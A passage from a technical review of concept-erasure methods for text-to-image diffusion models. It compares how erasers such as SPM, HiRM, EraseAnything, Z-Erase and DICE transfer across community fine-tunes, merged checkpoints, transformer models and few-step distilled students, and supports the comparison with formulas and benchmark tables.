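A list of names would be the simplest selector, but it misses descriptions and unlisted synonyms. Tsoumplekas and colleagues score a LoRA's importance by removing its trigger words from the prompt and measuring how far the text embedding moves. If the prompt instead describes a mouse with round black ears and red shorts, there are no trigger words to remove, so the score is zero. The gates inside single adapters also missed some paraphrases. Gaussian Core LoRA needs no separate selector, and Gong and colleagues report using it to erase up to 50 identities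 or styles jointly.

Loading extra erasers as a precaution also has drawbacks. Compositing averages the erasers' predictions, so a needed eraser loaded with three unneeded ones contributes only a quarter of the result. Mosaic has no way to detect unneeded erasers. It rescales each eraser's differences to run from 0 to 1, so even an eraser for an absent concept will usually be assigned some patches.

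Generation time also grows with each eraser. Compositing with k erasers needs k times as much computation as ordinary generation, so an image that normally takes three seconds takes about 15 seconds with five erasers. Mosaic also runs the original model. With two erasers and its masks active at all 28 steps, it needed 2.97 times the usual computation, which is consistent with three runs per step. Stopping the blending after the early and middle steps reduced this to 2.55 times and lowered the success rate from 43.1% to 40.9%. The LoRA files take little memory, but a provider that runs the predictions in parallel to save time needs working memory for each one. Neither paper reports memory use.

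### Can an eraser join the set later?

When a new takedown request arrives, someone else may already have trained a suitable eraser. DyME offers little reassurance that this eraser would combine well with others, because DyME's constraints apply during joint training and an eraser from another source was trained without them. The closest test is the version of DyME without constraints, which left a target in 40.0% to 67.0% of the CIFAR-100 images.

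The provider could train the new eraser itself, freeze the existing ones, and apply the two losses only to pairs that include the new one. Adding an eraser to a set of 300 creates 300 new pairs, compared with the 44,850 already in the set. This seems feasible because the losses need only the old files and the base model, but Liu and colleagues don't test it. It's also unclear whether training could find a free direction for the new eraser once the set contains many similar characters.

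Mosaic makes it easier to add new erasers. Ko and colleagues train each LoRA separately, with no orthogonality loss, and combine only the outputs. Any eraser that runs on the same Flux model and changes a limited region could in principle be added without retraining the others. However, all the erasers in their main test were trained with the same recipe, so the test doesn't show how Mosaic would handle erasers from different developers.

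## Whether an eraser works on community fine-tunes and merged checkpoints

An eraser trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 will load on community fine-tunes and merges of that model. The library of ready-made SPMs that Lyu and colleagues propose will work only if each SPM also erases its concept on those models without retraining.

### The argument for transfer

Fine-tuning adjusts the base model's weights but may leave the text encoder unchanged. Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, say that community models often keep it fixed, although they give no count. A fixed encoder still turns the word "Snoopy" into the same vectors. If the image network also still represents Snoopy in roughly the same directions, the eraser's update should still remove him.

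A short calculation for one cross-attention layer shows what this depends on. Let W be the layer's matrix in the base model, and c_tar and c_sur the text vectors of the target and the surrogate. A perfect eraser adds an update Δ that makes the layer respond to the target as it would to the surrogate:

(W + Δ) · c_tar = W · c_sur

A fine-tune of the same model has the matrix W + E, where E is whatever fine-tuning changed. With the old eraser loaded, its response to the target is

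(W + E + Δ) · c_tar = (W + E) · c_sur + E · (c_tar − c_sur)

The first term on the right is the fine-tune's response to the surrogate, which is the desired result. The second term is the transfer error. It is small if fine-tuning changed the target and the surrogate in much the same way, as it might in a model that makes all its pictures glossier. It can be large if someone fine-tuned the model on pictures of the target.

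The same formula covers merged checkpoints. If a merge adds half of the change E₁ from one fine-tune and half of E₂ from another, then E = ½E₁ + ½E₂, and the error is half of the first parent's error plus half of the second's. Under this simplification, merging can't produce an error if neither parent had one, and it halves the error contributed by a parent that had learned the target.

A complete network is less predictable because its layers also receive image features, which fine-tuning changes too, and because small errors in many layers can add up or cancel out.

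### Two ways for transfer to fail

The earlier two-dimensional example can show how an eraser behaves on an unfamiliar checkpoint. The target concept is a vector of length 1, and at strength 1 the eraser subtracts the vector's component along the eraser's direction. On the base model, the concept and the eraser point in the same direction, so the eraser removes the whole vector.

In one hypothetical case, fine-tuning halves the eraser's response, so strength 1 removes only half of the concept and doubling the strength removes the rest. In another, fine-tuning turns the concept's direction by 30 degrees. The eraser still removes everything along its own direction, but it cannot remove the part at right angles to it, which has length sin 30° = 0.5, at any strength. The table gives the length of the vector that remains in each case.

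| Case | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1.00 |
| Response halved | 0.50 | 0 |
| Direction turned by 30° | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An eraser transferred to another checkpoint can fail because its effect has halved or because its effect now points in a different direction. At strength 1, both failures can miss full erasure by the same amount. Raising the strength to 2 completes the erasure in the first case but overshoots in the second. Testing at one strength is therefore not enough to tell whether the eraser needs more strength or retraining.

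Increasing the eraser's strength may also harm related concepts. If the eraser responds less to the target on a fine-tuned or merged checkpoint, but as much as before to related concepts, doubling its strength doubles the harm to those concepts.

### How SPMs behave on other checkpoints

Lyu and colleagues trained SPMs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and loaded them on version 1.5, Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper-8. They report that the SPMs erased their targets and preserved other concepts. SPMs with a named surrogate also transferred, so a community model could draw one character in place of another without further training. The evidence for transfer consists of sample images, although the abstract mentions quantitative and qualitative results across seven models. The images show that transfer sometimes works, but not how often it fails. Lyu and colleagues also don't say which of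 the three community models are merges.

The Facilitated Transport gate should carry over unchanged to a fine-tune, because it only compares the prompt with the concept's name. But this means it doesn't account for what the fine-tune draws by default. If a community model tends to draw people nude whatever the prompt, the gate will still barely activate the eraser on an innocent prompt.

One of the two partial failures in the samples involves an eraser for cats. On the community models, the cats disappeared or turned into people, but the people often still had cat ears. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the models associate cat ears with humans more than with cats, since both the official model and the community models draw people when the prompt is "cat ears". If they are right, the ears remain because the eraser doesn't cover them, not because it transfers poorly, and they should also remain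 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Running the same prompts on that model would test this.

The SPM's surrogate is the empty prompt, so it pushes the picture towards whatever the model draws when given no prompt. Lyu and colleagues note that popular community models are often optimised for human figures. An eraser that leaves an empty landscape on the base model might therefore leave a person on a fine-tune, even if it removes the cat equally well on both.

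The other failure concerns nudity. Lyu and colleagues transferred the nudity SPM to Chilloutmix, which they describe as optimised towards such content, and show eight I2P prompts for which it suppressed exposed body parts. But in one of their failure cases, the SPM left the figures on a community model unclothed at strength 1.0, and clothes appeared only when the strength was raised to 2.0.

A strength of 1.0 may have been too weak on every model, since Lyu and colleagues used 2.0 for their nudity experiments, including those on the original model. The result could therefore look like a halved response, which more strength can repair, even if transfer didn't weaken the eraser. Running the eraser at 1.0 and 2.0 on both models with the same prompts would show whether it did.

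### What the time saving assumes

Training SPMs to erase 20 concepts from five models takes 24 hours, compared with 70 for ESD, but only if every SPM transfers across the models. If each model needed its own SPMs, training would take 5 × 24 = 120 hours, and ESD would be much faster.

Partial transfer could still save training time. Two rounds of SPM training take 48 hours and three take 72, so SPMs are faster to train only if at most two sets of erasers can serve all five models. To find out which models need the second set, a company would also have to check 20 erasers on five checkpoints, or 100 combinations, although it should test its ESD models just as carefully.

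### Erasing the concept in the text encoder

Putting the eraser in the text encoder seems sensible if checkpoints share the same encoder but have different image networks. The calculation for a single layer supports this. A perfect text-encoder eraser replaces the vector c_tar with c_sur before it reaches the image network. The fine-tuned layer then computes (W + E) · c_sur, which is the desired response, so the transfer error is zero however much fine-tuning changed the layer.

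Fuchi and Takagi built such an eraser with very little training. They take four real photographs of the target, add noise to them, and have Stable Diffusion 1.5 predict the noise from a caption that names the target. Ordinary training would reduce the error of this prediction. Theirs increases it, and changes only the text encoder:

L = −‖ε − ε_θ(x, t, c_φ(y))‖²

Here x is the noisy photograph, y is the caption, and c_φ is the text encoder, whose weights φ are the only ones that change. Unlimited training would wreck the encoder, so Fuchi and Takagi stop after four or five passes through the photographs, which take seven or eight seconds. The method retrains the feed-forward layers in every block of the encoder and the attention layer in the last block. It therefore produces a replacement encoder rather than a small adapter, though Fuchi and Takagi suggest that an adapter could do the same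 job.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method erased objects well. A classifier recognised ten object classes in 85% of the original model's images and in 2.6% after erasure. The method was worse at preserving related styles. After it erased Monet's style, pictures in Van Gogh's style had an FID of 252 against the original model's pictures, compared with 57 for an SPM. Fuchi and Takagi fairly object that this measure favours methods trained to reproduce the original model's images, but the gap is large. An encoder that damages related concepts in one checkpoint would probably damage them in others too.

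The paper tests transfer by putting an encoder with Snoopy erased into Stable Diffusion 1.4 and one with the Eiffel Tower erased into DreamShaper. The erased concept disappeared from the sample images in both cases. The paper concludes that erasing a concept from an encoder guarantees its removal from every model that uses that encoder.

The shared encoder guarantees only that each model receives the same altered vectors, not that the erasure works in each one. Training used only one image network to evaluate the result and specified no replacement concept, so another network might produce different images from those vectors. A fine-tune could also generate the target when the prompt doesn't name it, for example because many of its training pictures of Paris included the Eiffel Tower.

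The method also depends on the checkpoint having the original encoder. If a fine-tune's developer trained the encoder too, replacing it removes part of what the fine-tune learned, such as the meaning of a new trigger word. Adding only the difference between the erased and the original encoder would keep those changes, but the transfer error could then return inside the encoder. A provider can check beforehand whether the encoder was changed by comparing its weights with the original ones. A merge of models that all kept the original encoder should have it too.

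### HiRM: training the first block to change the last

HiRM, the text-encoder method from Lee and colleagues, makes more selective changes. It builds on Diff-QuickFix, which edits a single matrix in the encoder's first block, where other researchers had located much of the information about visual attributes. Diff-QuickFix is fast, but when Lee and colleagues used it to erase nudity, the model became worse at following everyday prompts.

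They first tried training the first block to turn its own output for nudity prompts into random vectors. This removed almost all nudity and ruined the model. The first block seems to produce basic features that many concepts share, and complete concepts take shape only in later blocks. HiRM therefore still trains only the first block but sets the goal at the final one. For a prompt of T tokens, the loss is

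L = (1/T) · Σ_t ‖h_t − k · r_t‖²

where h_t is the final block's vector for token t, r_t a random direction of length 1, and k a factor that sets how far to push. In another version, vectors for a harmless phrase take the place of the random ones. Training uses no photographs and no list of concepts to preserve.

The table compares the approaches on 931 of the I2P prompts. The CLIP score is for 1,000 everyday captions.

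| Eraser | Images with nudity | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.81% | 0.310 |
| Diff-QuickFix | 7.09% | 0.273 |
| First block, random target for its own output | 0.75% | 0.187 |
| HiRM, random target for the final output | 2.47% | 0.301 |

HiRM erases concepts slightly less thoroughly so that the model still follows its prompts. Prompt-following may matter even more when an encoder is transferred than in a single model, since a damaged encoder would harm every checkpoint that receives it.

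### HiRM on Flux and on a LoRA-tuned model

Lee and colleagues tested HiRM on Flux, a much more distant model. Flux has a different image network from Stable Diffusion and reads each prompt with two text encoders, CLIP and a language model called T5. They replaced CLIP with HiRM's version and left T5 unchanged. The table shows the percentage of images with nudity for the random-target version of HiRM. Ring-A-Bell and MMA are collections of hostile prompts, and the number after Ring-A-Bell refers to prompt length.

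| Test prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | With HiRM | Flux | Flux with HiRM | Flux with Diff-QuickFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, 16 | 95.79 | 0.00 | 88.42 | 37.89 | 57.89 |
| Ring-A-Bell, 77 | 89.47 | 0.00 | 87.37 | 44.21 | 64.21 |
| MMA | 67.90 | 8.00 | 25.40 | 9.70 | 12.20 |
| I2P | 17.80 | 0.96 | 4.49 | 3.23 | 4.44 |

The eraser works less well on Flux than on Stable Diffusion. On the I2P prompts, it removed 95% of the nude images from Stable Diffusion but only 28% from Flux. On the longest Ring-A-Bell prompts, it removed all the nude images from Stable Diffusion and about half from Flux. This is probably because T5 still passes on the full meaning of the prompt. The swap did no measurable harm on everyday captions, where Flux's CLIP score stayed at 0.308.

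Training an eraser on Flux itself can work much better than transferring HiRM's encoder, though HiRM needs no training on Flux. Concept Ablation, retrained for Flux, left nudity in 11.58% of the images for the shorter Ring-A-Bell prompts and 6.32% for the longest. Retrained ESD did slightly worse than the transferred encoder on the shorter prompts but better on the longest, where it left nudity in 32.63% of the images.

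Lee and colleagues see the weak result for Diff-QuickFix as evidence that changing the text encoder doesn't guarantee good transfer. The comparison supports this, but Diff-QuickFix also erased nudity less effectively on Stable Diffusion, so transfer may not explain the whole gap.

The other test is closer to how people ordinarily use community fine-tunes. It paired an image network carrying a LoRA that makes pictures more attractive with text encoders from which HiRM had erased "dog" or "frog". In the sample images, the target disappeared while cats, rabbits, lakes and the sea remained. UCE and MACE, which change the image network, also suppressed the targets when combined with the LoRA, but UCE changed the cat's pose and MACE removed the cat along with the dog. All the samples include the LoRA, so they can't show whether it made this damage worse. The LoRA also changes the look of everything,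 which is the easy case in the calculation above. A LoRA trained on one breed of dog would be a harder test.

### Computing a new eraser for each checkpoint

*SPEED* also shows erasure on DreamShaper and Realistic Vision and calls this transferability, but it uses the word for reusing the method rather than a finished update. The formula for SPEED's update contains the layer's own matrix W, so the update has to be computed again for each new checkpoint, using that checkpoint's matrix.

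Computing the eraser on the fine-tune itself avoids most of the transfer error. Without the part of the formula that protects other concepts, the update for a target is W · (c_sur − c_tar) on the base model and (W + E) · (c_sur − c_tar) on the fine-tune. E is the fine-tune's own change to the weights, which an eraser computed on the base model leaves out. In the samples for DreamShaper and Realistic Vision, the prompts name both Snoopy and Van Gogh's style, and the method erases either one or both. When it erases only Snoopy, the background keeps Van Gogh's style. Like the samples for SPMs, these don't show how often the method fails.

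SPEED weakens the argument that transfer saves time. It erases ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 3.8 seconds and 50 in 4.2 seconds, so erasing 20 concepts from each of five checkpoints should take about 20 seconds in total, compared with 24 hours to train 20 SPMs. SPEED was not available to Lyu and colleagues in 2023, when the fastest of the older fine-tuning methods in their comparison, Concept Ablation, needed 40 hours.

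SPEED represents each concept by one text vector, so the update for a single concept has rank 1 and would fit in a LoRA file. A provider could recompute the update for each checkpoint and concept and distribute each one as a separate file. An eraser that transfers between checkpoints would still help people who can load a LoRA but don't want to run another program, or who need to erase a kind of concept that SPEED handles poorly.

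### Fine-tunes that learned the target themselves

Transferring an eraser from one model to a fine-tuned checkpoint is hardest when the checkpoint's developer added the target concept. Suppose an illustrator's style is too obscure for Stable Diffusion to know, and someone fine-tunes the model on her pictures. An eraser trained on the original model with her name as the target has almost nothing to erase. It learns to steer away from whatever the original model associates with her name, which may have little to do with her work.

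A text-encoder eraser might do better, because it changes the vectors for her name whether or not the original image network can generate her likeness from them. This works only if the fine-tune kept the encoder and uses the same name. If its developer invented a trigger word instead, an eraser for her real name may do nothing when users type that word.

The UnlearnCanvas benchmark of painting styles and objects includes a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures in 60 styles. Some of these, such as "Meteor Shower" and "Superstring", have names that the original model would probably not render as painting styles. HiRM erased single styles from the fine-tuned model with a success rate of about 96%, so a text-encoder eraser can remove styles that fine-tuning has taught or reinforced. Lee and colleagues trained HiRM on the fine-tuned model itself, so the result doesn't show whether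 an eraser trained on one model works on another.

### A test that could settle the question

The same benchmark could test this directly. Researchers would train one eraser for Van Gogh's style and another for "Meteor Shower" on plain Stable Diffusion 1.5, then load each on the UnlearnCanvas fine-tune. Stable Diffusion can already produce Van Gogh's style, so the difference between the two results would show how much harder it is to erase something that the fine-tune added. Erasers trained directly on the fine-tune would show what is achievable there. Running the test with both an SPM and HiRM would check whether the text encoder is the better place for a transferable eraser.

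Merged checkpoints are easy to make for testing. Adding 25%, 50% or 75% of the fine-tune's weight changes to the original model gives three merges whose contents are known. If the calculation for a single layer is a good guide, the transfer error should grow in proportion to the percentage added. The number of images showing the target concept may not, since concepts can vanish or reappear abruptly as the weights change gradually. Tests would then need to cover merges of two different fine-tunes, which are closer to what people share.

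Each eraser needs testing at several strengths, such as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Generating 200 images at each strength on the original model, the fine-tune and the three merges would produce 5,000 images and take about four and a half hours at the speed Lyu and colleagues report for an SPM. A classifier would then count the images that still show the target. The results at strength 0 are essential because some checkpoints produce the target less often even without the eraser.

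If a transferred eraser matches the directly trained one at a higher strength, its effect has weakened and users can compensate by raising the strength. If the count levels off well above that of the directly trained eraser, the concept's representation has probably shifted in a direction that the old update doesn't affect, and the checkpoint needs a new eraser. The researchers would also have to measure how well each checkpoint still draws other styles and objects, since a high strength can lower the count by ruining the images.

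## Erasers on transformer-based and few-step image generators

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its community fine-tunes share a U-Net with cross-attention layers, so an eraser made for one of them loads on all the others. Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 use a transformer instead, which has no matching layers for the eraser to attach to, so researchers have had to design new erasers for these models. Erasers also tend to work less well on the faster versions that many people run, which make an image in four steps or fewer.

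### What changed after the U-Net

Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 put the text tokens and image patches into one sequence, in which every position can attend to every other. For a 512 × 512 pixel image, Flux's sequence has 256 positions for text and 1,024 for patches. ESD-x, UCE and MACE all change the matrices of separate cross-attention layers, which neither model has, so using these methods on Flux requires choosing other layers first.

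Flux also uses a different text encoder, T5, which Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe in *EraseAnything* as a language model that suits whole sentences better than single words. When they searched T5's vocabulary for the words closest to "nude", the top three were "lean", "deer" and "girl". A method that uses word similarity to decide which concepts to protect would choose the wrong ones here.

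A change that causes less trouble is that the network predicts a velocity instead of noise. Let x₀ be the compressed image and x₁ pure noise. Training mixes them along a straight line,

z = (1 − σ) · x₀ + σ · x₁

and the network learns to predict v = x₁ − x₀, the direction from the image to the noise. Generation starts at σ = 1 and moves against the velocity in small steps. The ESD training target keeps its form, with v in place of ε, so the recipe for an eraser can move to a new architecture even when the finished file can't.

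*FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes DVE, a method that corrects the velocity during generation, but only when it points towards the unwanted concept. DVE does not change the model's weights, so it needs no matching layers. Like Safe Latent Diffusion, it is part of the sampling code, so there is no adapter to share.

### EraseAnything: a LoRA for Flux

Each text token has its own column in the attention map, so Gao and colleagues first tried setting the columns for the unwanted word to zero. This removed "soccer" from the picture, but the misspelling "soccerrs" brought it back. Jiang and colleagues tested the same method on another transformer, Z-Image Turbo. It left nudity in 21.8% of images for ordinary prompts and 82.8% for prompts from the Ring-A-Bell attack.

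EraseAnything (ICML 2025) trains a LoRA to erase concepts from Flux. Most of the text processing relevant to erasure happens in Flux's dual-stream blocks, where text tokens and image patches have separate query, key and value matrices but are processed together in the attention step. The LoRA changes only the query and key matrices for text and takes up 3.57 MB per concept.

Gao and colleagues describe the training as a two-level optimization. The lower level erases the target, using the ESD loss with η = 1 and an attention regularizer:

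L_attn = Σ_k a_k

Here a_k is the attention from the whole sequence to token k, and the sum runs over the tokens in the target's name. In early attempts, the LoRA overfitted to the name's position in the prompt, so the program now shuffles the prompt's words. Flux generates much the same image from a shuffled prompt.

The upper level preserves everything else. One of its losses trains the LoRA on 6 to 10 images that the original model generated for a prompt such as "a nude girl", so that the model can still draw a girl. Those images also show the nudity, so this loss seems to work partly against the erasure. A follow-up, *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), defines the loss for the preserved concepts only.

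The other upper-level loss is contrastive. A language model suggests three unrelated words, and a dictionary program supplies a synonym, such as "naked". The program puts each word into the same prompt in turn and records its attention features F. Training should make the target's features more like those of the unrelated words and less like the synonym's, until "nude" no longer refers to anything in particular. The published formula is

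L_rsc = log [ Σᵢ exp(F_tar · Fᵢ / τ) / exp(F_tar · F_syn / τ) ], with τ = 0.07

Minimising this loss would do the opposite of what is intended. If the target's similarity is 0.9 to the synonym and 0.3 to each unrelated word, the loss is −7.5. Successful training would swap these values, which would raise the loss to 9.7. The fraction is presumably printed upside down, and Fan and colleagues repeat it.

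A strict two-level optimization would solve the erasing problem completely before each preserving step. EraseAnything simply takes one step of each in turn.

The main test ran Flux.1 Dev on the I2P prompts and used NudeNet with a threshold of 0.6. The "explicit" column adds up Fan and colleagues' detailed results for buttocks, female breasts and genitalia only.

| Method | All detections | Explicit | FID, everyday captions | CLIP score, everyday captions |
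|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev, unerased | 605 | 200 | 21.32 | 30.87 |
| ESD-x | 506 | 175 | 23.08 | 28.44 |
| ESD-u | 312 | 87 | 22.48 | 28.07 |
| MACE | 256 | 94 | 24.15 | 29.52 |
| UCE | 173 | 50 | 30.71 | 24.56 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 59 | 21.75 | 30.24 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 40 | 21.67 | 30.35 |

EraseAnything reduces detections by about two thirds and barely affects everyday images, whereas UCE badly damages them. UnHype later left far fewer detections on Flux.

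The advantage over older methods may come largely from tuning. Ziv and Sharif searched for good settings for ESD and UCE on Flux Dev and tested them with 1,000 more explicit prompts. ESD left nudity in 5.7% of images, EraseAnything in 8.2% and UCE in 21.1%, compared with 25.6% for the unerased model. This reverses the order of the three methods in the table.

Other results in the two EraseAnything papers are hard to use. Gao and colleagues report that CLIP recognised 91.7% of the preserved concepts after objects were erased, while Fan and colleagues give 26.7% for the same method. Both report 12.5% for the erased objects, so they must have measured preservation differently. For artists' styles, Fan and colleagues compare their Flux results with scores for ESD-x, UCE and MACE identical to those Lu and colleagues published for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The comparison therefore doesn't show how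 well the older methods erase styles from Flux.

### Z-Erase: changing the text but not the image

Z-Image Turbo and HunyuanImage-3.0 are single-stream transformers, which use the same query, key and value matrices for text tokens and image patches. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned these shared matrices with ESD or EraseAnything, the models produced only noise.

Suppose a layer passes two-dimensional vectors on unchanged, and an eraser sets the first coordinate to zero. That coordinate might represent nudity in text tokens but brightness in image patches. An ordinary LoRA would then remove a patch's brightness whatever the prompt, turning (0.8, 0.6) into (0, 0.6).

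Z-Erase applies the LoRA only to the text tokens. If H contains all the tokens as rows, the layer computes

H′ = HW + S · H · ΔW

where S is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each text token and a 0 for each image patch. A patch h still gives hW, while a text token gives h(W + ΔW). The picture can still change, because the patches attend to the altered text.

This solution makes the eraser harder to distribute. Fusing it into the model's weights, or loading it with an ordinary LoRA loader, would apply W + ΔW to the patches as well and probably bring back the noise. Users therefore need software that handles the two kinds of token separately.

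Erasure and preservation also conflict more in these models. Z-Erase minimises L_erase + λ · L_preserve, where the erasing part combines the ESD loss and the attention regularizer. The preserving part penalises changes to the predictions for the empty prompt and for unrelated concepts. Training adjusts the weight λ after each step:

λ_new = λ − β · [(L_before − L_after)/μ + tolerance]

L_before and L_after are the preservation loss before and after the step, μ is the learning rate (0.001), β is 0.1 and the tolerance is 0.001. If the loss rises by 0.000005, the bracket is −0.005 + 0.001 = −0.004, and λ rises by 0.0004. If the loss stays the same, λ falls by 0.0001. Preservation therefore gets more weight only when its loss rises too much. Fan and colleagues use the same idea in EraseAnything++.

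The main experiment tested Z-Image Turbo on the I2P prompts, using NudeNet to detect nudity and Q16 to detect violence. The FID and CLIP scores are for the models with nudity erased.

| Method | Nudity detections | Violence detections | FID, everyday captions | CLIP score, everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image Turbo, unerased | 649 | 1,086 | 26.33 | 31.47 |
| ESD-u | 362 | 668 | 31.96 | 27.13 |
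| MACE | 199 | 382 | 28.75 | 30.48 |
| UCE | 157 | 561 | 38.38 | 21.66 |
| EraseAnything | 294 | – | 26.63 | 31.10 |
| Z-Erase | 161 | 324 | 26.46 | 31.25 |

Z-Erase has the best balance between erasing and preserving. The older fine-tuning methods needed Z-Erase's text-only LoRA to work at all, so the table mainly compares what each method trains the adapter to do. Without the attention regularizer, Z-Erase's nudity detections rose from 161 to 235.

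Z-Erase's results are much less convincing for objects than for artistic styles. The CLIP score of erased objects such as churches fell only from 24.7 to 23.1, while that of erased styles fell from 33.6 to 26.1. For celebrities, Z-Erase did about as well as MACE. The score of the erased people fell from 33.91 to 23.52 with Z-Erase and to 24.06 with MACE, and the score of the preserved people fell from 32.24 to 28.34 with Z-Erase and to 28.52 with MACE.

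### Faster models that learn from slower ones

By default, Flux Dev runs its network 50 times to make an image. Few-step distillation trains a student model to reach a similar result in one to four larger steps, with the original model as its teacher. The student usually has the same architecture as the teacher and starts from its weights.

Ziv and Sharif studied two pairs of models, each consisting of a teacher and a student trained from it. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo was trained to imitate Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and to produce images that a second network rates as realistic. Ziv and Sharif trained the other student, Flux SCFM, from Flux Dev themselves, teaching it to cover in one step what would otherwise take two smaller ones. They also tested the popular Flux Schnell, but its developer, Black Forest Labs, hasn't disclosed its teacher.

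They generated five images for each of 1,000 explicit prompts and counted those in which NudeNet found an exposed intimate body part. The students ran for four steps, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large for 28 and Flux Dev for 50. The table gives the share of images with nudity after each eraser was trained directly on the model being tested.

| Eraser | SD 3.5 Large (teacher) | SD 3.5 Turbo (student) | Flux Dev (teacher) | Flux SCFM (student) |
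|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| ESD | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 22.5% | 21.1% | 27.8% |

Every method leaves more nudity in the student than in the teacher, partly because the students produce more of it even without an eraser. UCE removed 24% of the nude images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 30% from its student, Turbo, so in relative terms it worked better on Turbo. EraseAnything's effectiveness dropped the most between the two models, from removing 39% of nude images to removing 7%.

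The number of sampling steps affects erasure even when the weights stay the same. When EraseAnything was used to erase nudity from Flux Dev, 8.2% of images still showed nudity at 50 steps and 10.0% at 16.

### Loading a teacher's eraser onto its student

Instead of training an eraser on the student, a developer can erase the concept from the teacher and then distil the erased teacher, which requires a new distillation run for each concept. The developer can also train a LoRA on the teacher and load it onto the student, which requires access to the teacher and the same architecture in both models.

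Ziv and Sharif used EraseAnything to compare all three approaches to erasing nudity. They did not test erasing before distillation on Stable Diffusion 3.5 because it would have taken too much computation. No approach made a student as safe as the erased teacher, but loading the eraser into the student came closest. The student's nudity rate with the loaded eraser is therefore between 8.2% and 16.3% on Flux SCFM, and between 14.8% and 29.9% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo.

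A better training method may help as much as transfer does. ESD, trained directly on the two students, left nudity in 8.4% and 15.0% of images. The transferred EraseAnything eraser left it in at least 8.2% and 14.8%, so it beat ESD by at most about a quarter of a percentage point, if at all.

An eraser can transfer between models that share an architecture. On Flux SCFM, the loaded eraser removed at least half of the nude images, but the same file could not be loaded on Z-Image Turbo. As with community fine-tunes, an eraser that loads may still fail to erase the concept. Distillation changes both the weights and the number of steps, and either change can weaken the eraser. A library like the one Lyu and colleagues proposed would need separate erasers for each architecture, and these would need testing on each distilled version at the number of steps people use.

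### Why erasers learn less from a student

A direct conflict between training for speed and training for erasure doesn't seem to explain this. Ziv and Sharif compared the directions in which the two push the weights during the first eighth of SCFM distillation. The average cosine between them stayed between −0.016 and 0.011, so they are almost at right angles.

A more likely cause is the direction that ESD tries to remove, δ = v(c) − v(empty). A student such as Turbo learns to produce the guided prediction in a single run, so its prediction for the concept is roughly v(empty) + ω · δ, where ω is the teacher's guidance scale. If the student's prediction for the empty prompt stayed the same, subtracting it would leave ω · δ, which is longer than δ but points in the same direction. But distillation doesn't train the empty-prompt prediction directly, and it drifts as the shared weights change,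 so the result of the subtraction also includes this drift.

Ziv and Sharif measured how far the directions differ, and how strongly each model's output reacts to small random changes in its weights:

| Models compared | Cosine between their directions for "nudity" | Length of the faster model's direction, relative to the slower one's | Reaction to small weight changes, relative to the slower model |
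|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Turbo and Large | 0.30 | 1.2 to 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Flux Schnell and Dev | 0.07 | 2 to 5 | 4.4 |
| Flux SCFM and Dev | 0.64 | about 1.4 | 1.1 |

Flux SCFM stays closest to its teacher, and ESD and EraseAnything also work better on it than on Turbo. The Schnell figures may partly reflect an unknown teacher that differs from Flux Dev. These measurements could also explain why the loaded eraser, which learned from the teacher's undistorted direction, did better than the one trained on the student.

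The extra length doesn't seem harmful in itself. Lowering the guidance scale to 1 during eraser training shortens the direction, but it raised the nudity rate after EraseAnything from 16.3% to 26.3% on Flux SCFM. The change of direction is therefore the more plausible problem, although Ziv and Sharif stress that they haven't established a full causal explanation.

### DICE: an eraser trained for the student

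Ziv and Sharif's DICE trains a LoRA directly on the few-step model. It keeps the ESD loss and EraseAnything's attention regularizer but changes two other parts of training.

- The student first generates a finished image of the concept, and the program mixes it with a random amount of noise. Erasers usually train on half-finished images from the model's own sampling steps, which for a few-step model are mostly noise. That is where the student's predictions are most fragile.
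- A preservation loss keeps the predictions close to those of the unerased student. The usual training target, x₁ − x₀, would pull the student away from what it learned in distillation.

HPSv2 estimates how much people would like the model's images for harmless prompts, and a higher score is better.

| Model | Nudity, no eraser | Nudity, best older method | Nudity, DICE | HPSv2, no eraser | HPSv2, DICE |
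|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Turbo | 32.3% | 15.0% (ESD) | 3.2% | 0.2874 | 0.2830 |
| Flux Schnell | 23.5% | 16.1% (EraseAnything) | 4.6% | 0.2909 | 0.2887 |
| Flux SCFM | 32.8% | 8.4% (ESD) | 5.3% | 0.2781 | 0.2774 |

By this count, both students with a known teacher are safer after DICE than their teachers are after ESD. A second detector, SD-Checker, gave the opposite result, flagging 43.1% of Turbo's images and 42.2% of Flux SCFM's after DICE, compared with 38.9% and 32.5% for their teachers after ESD. One attack using hostile prompts still produced nudity for 26.5% to 50.0% of its prompts, depending on the model.

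Both changes help balance erasure against image quality. Without the new preservation loss, Turbo's nudity rate rose to 12.5%. With ordinary half-finished images, the rate fell to 2.7%, but the HPSv2 score dropped to 0.2652. Some of DICE's lead over EraseAnything may come from the size of its adapter, which uses rank-256 LoRAs on the query, key, value and output matrices for both text and image. The ablations don't vary the adapter's size.

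DICE needs only 100 training steps, which take about five minutes on an H100 GPU. This is fast enough for a provider to train a new eraser for each few-step model, so there is less reason to reuse one from the teacher.

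## Whether erasure survives further fine-tuning and other adapters

People usually modify the models they download, for example by training them on pictures of their own products or loading a LoRA for a drawing style. These changes can bring back a concept that an earlier developer erased, even when the user isn't trying to restore it. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur et al., 2024) called this concept resurgence and was the first systematic study of it.

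### Training on other celebrities

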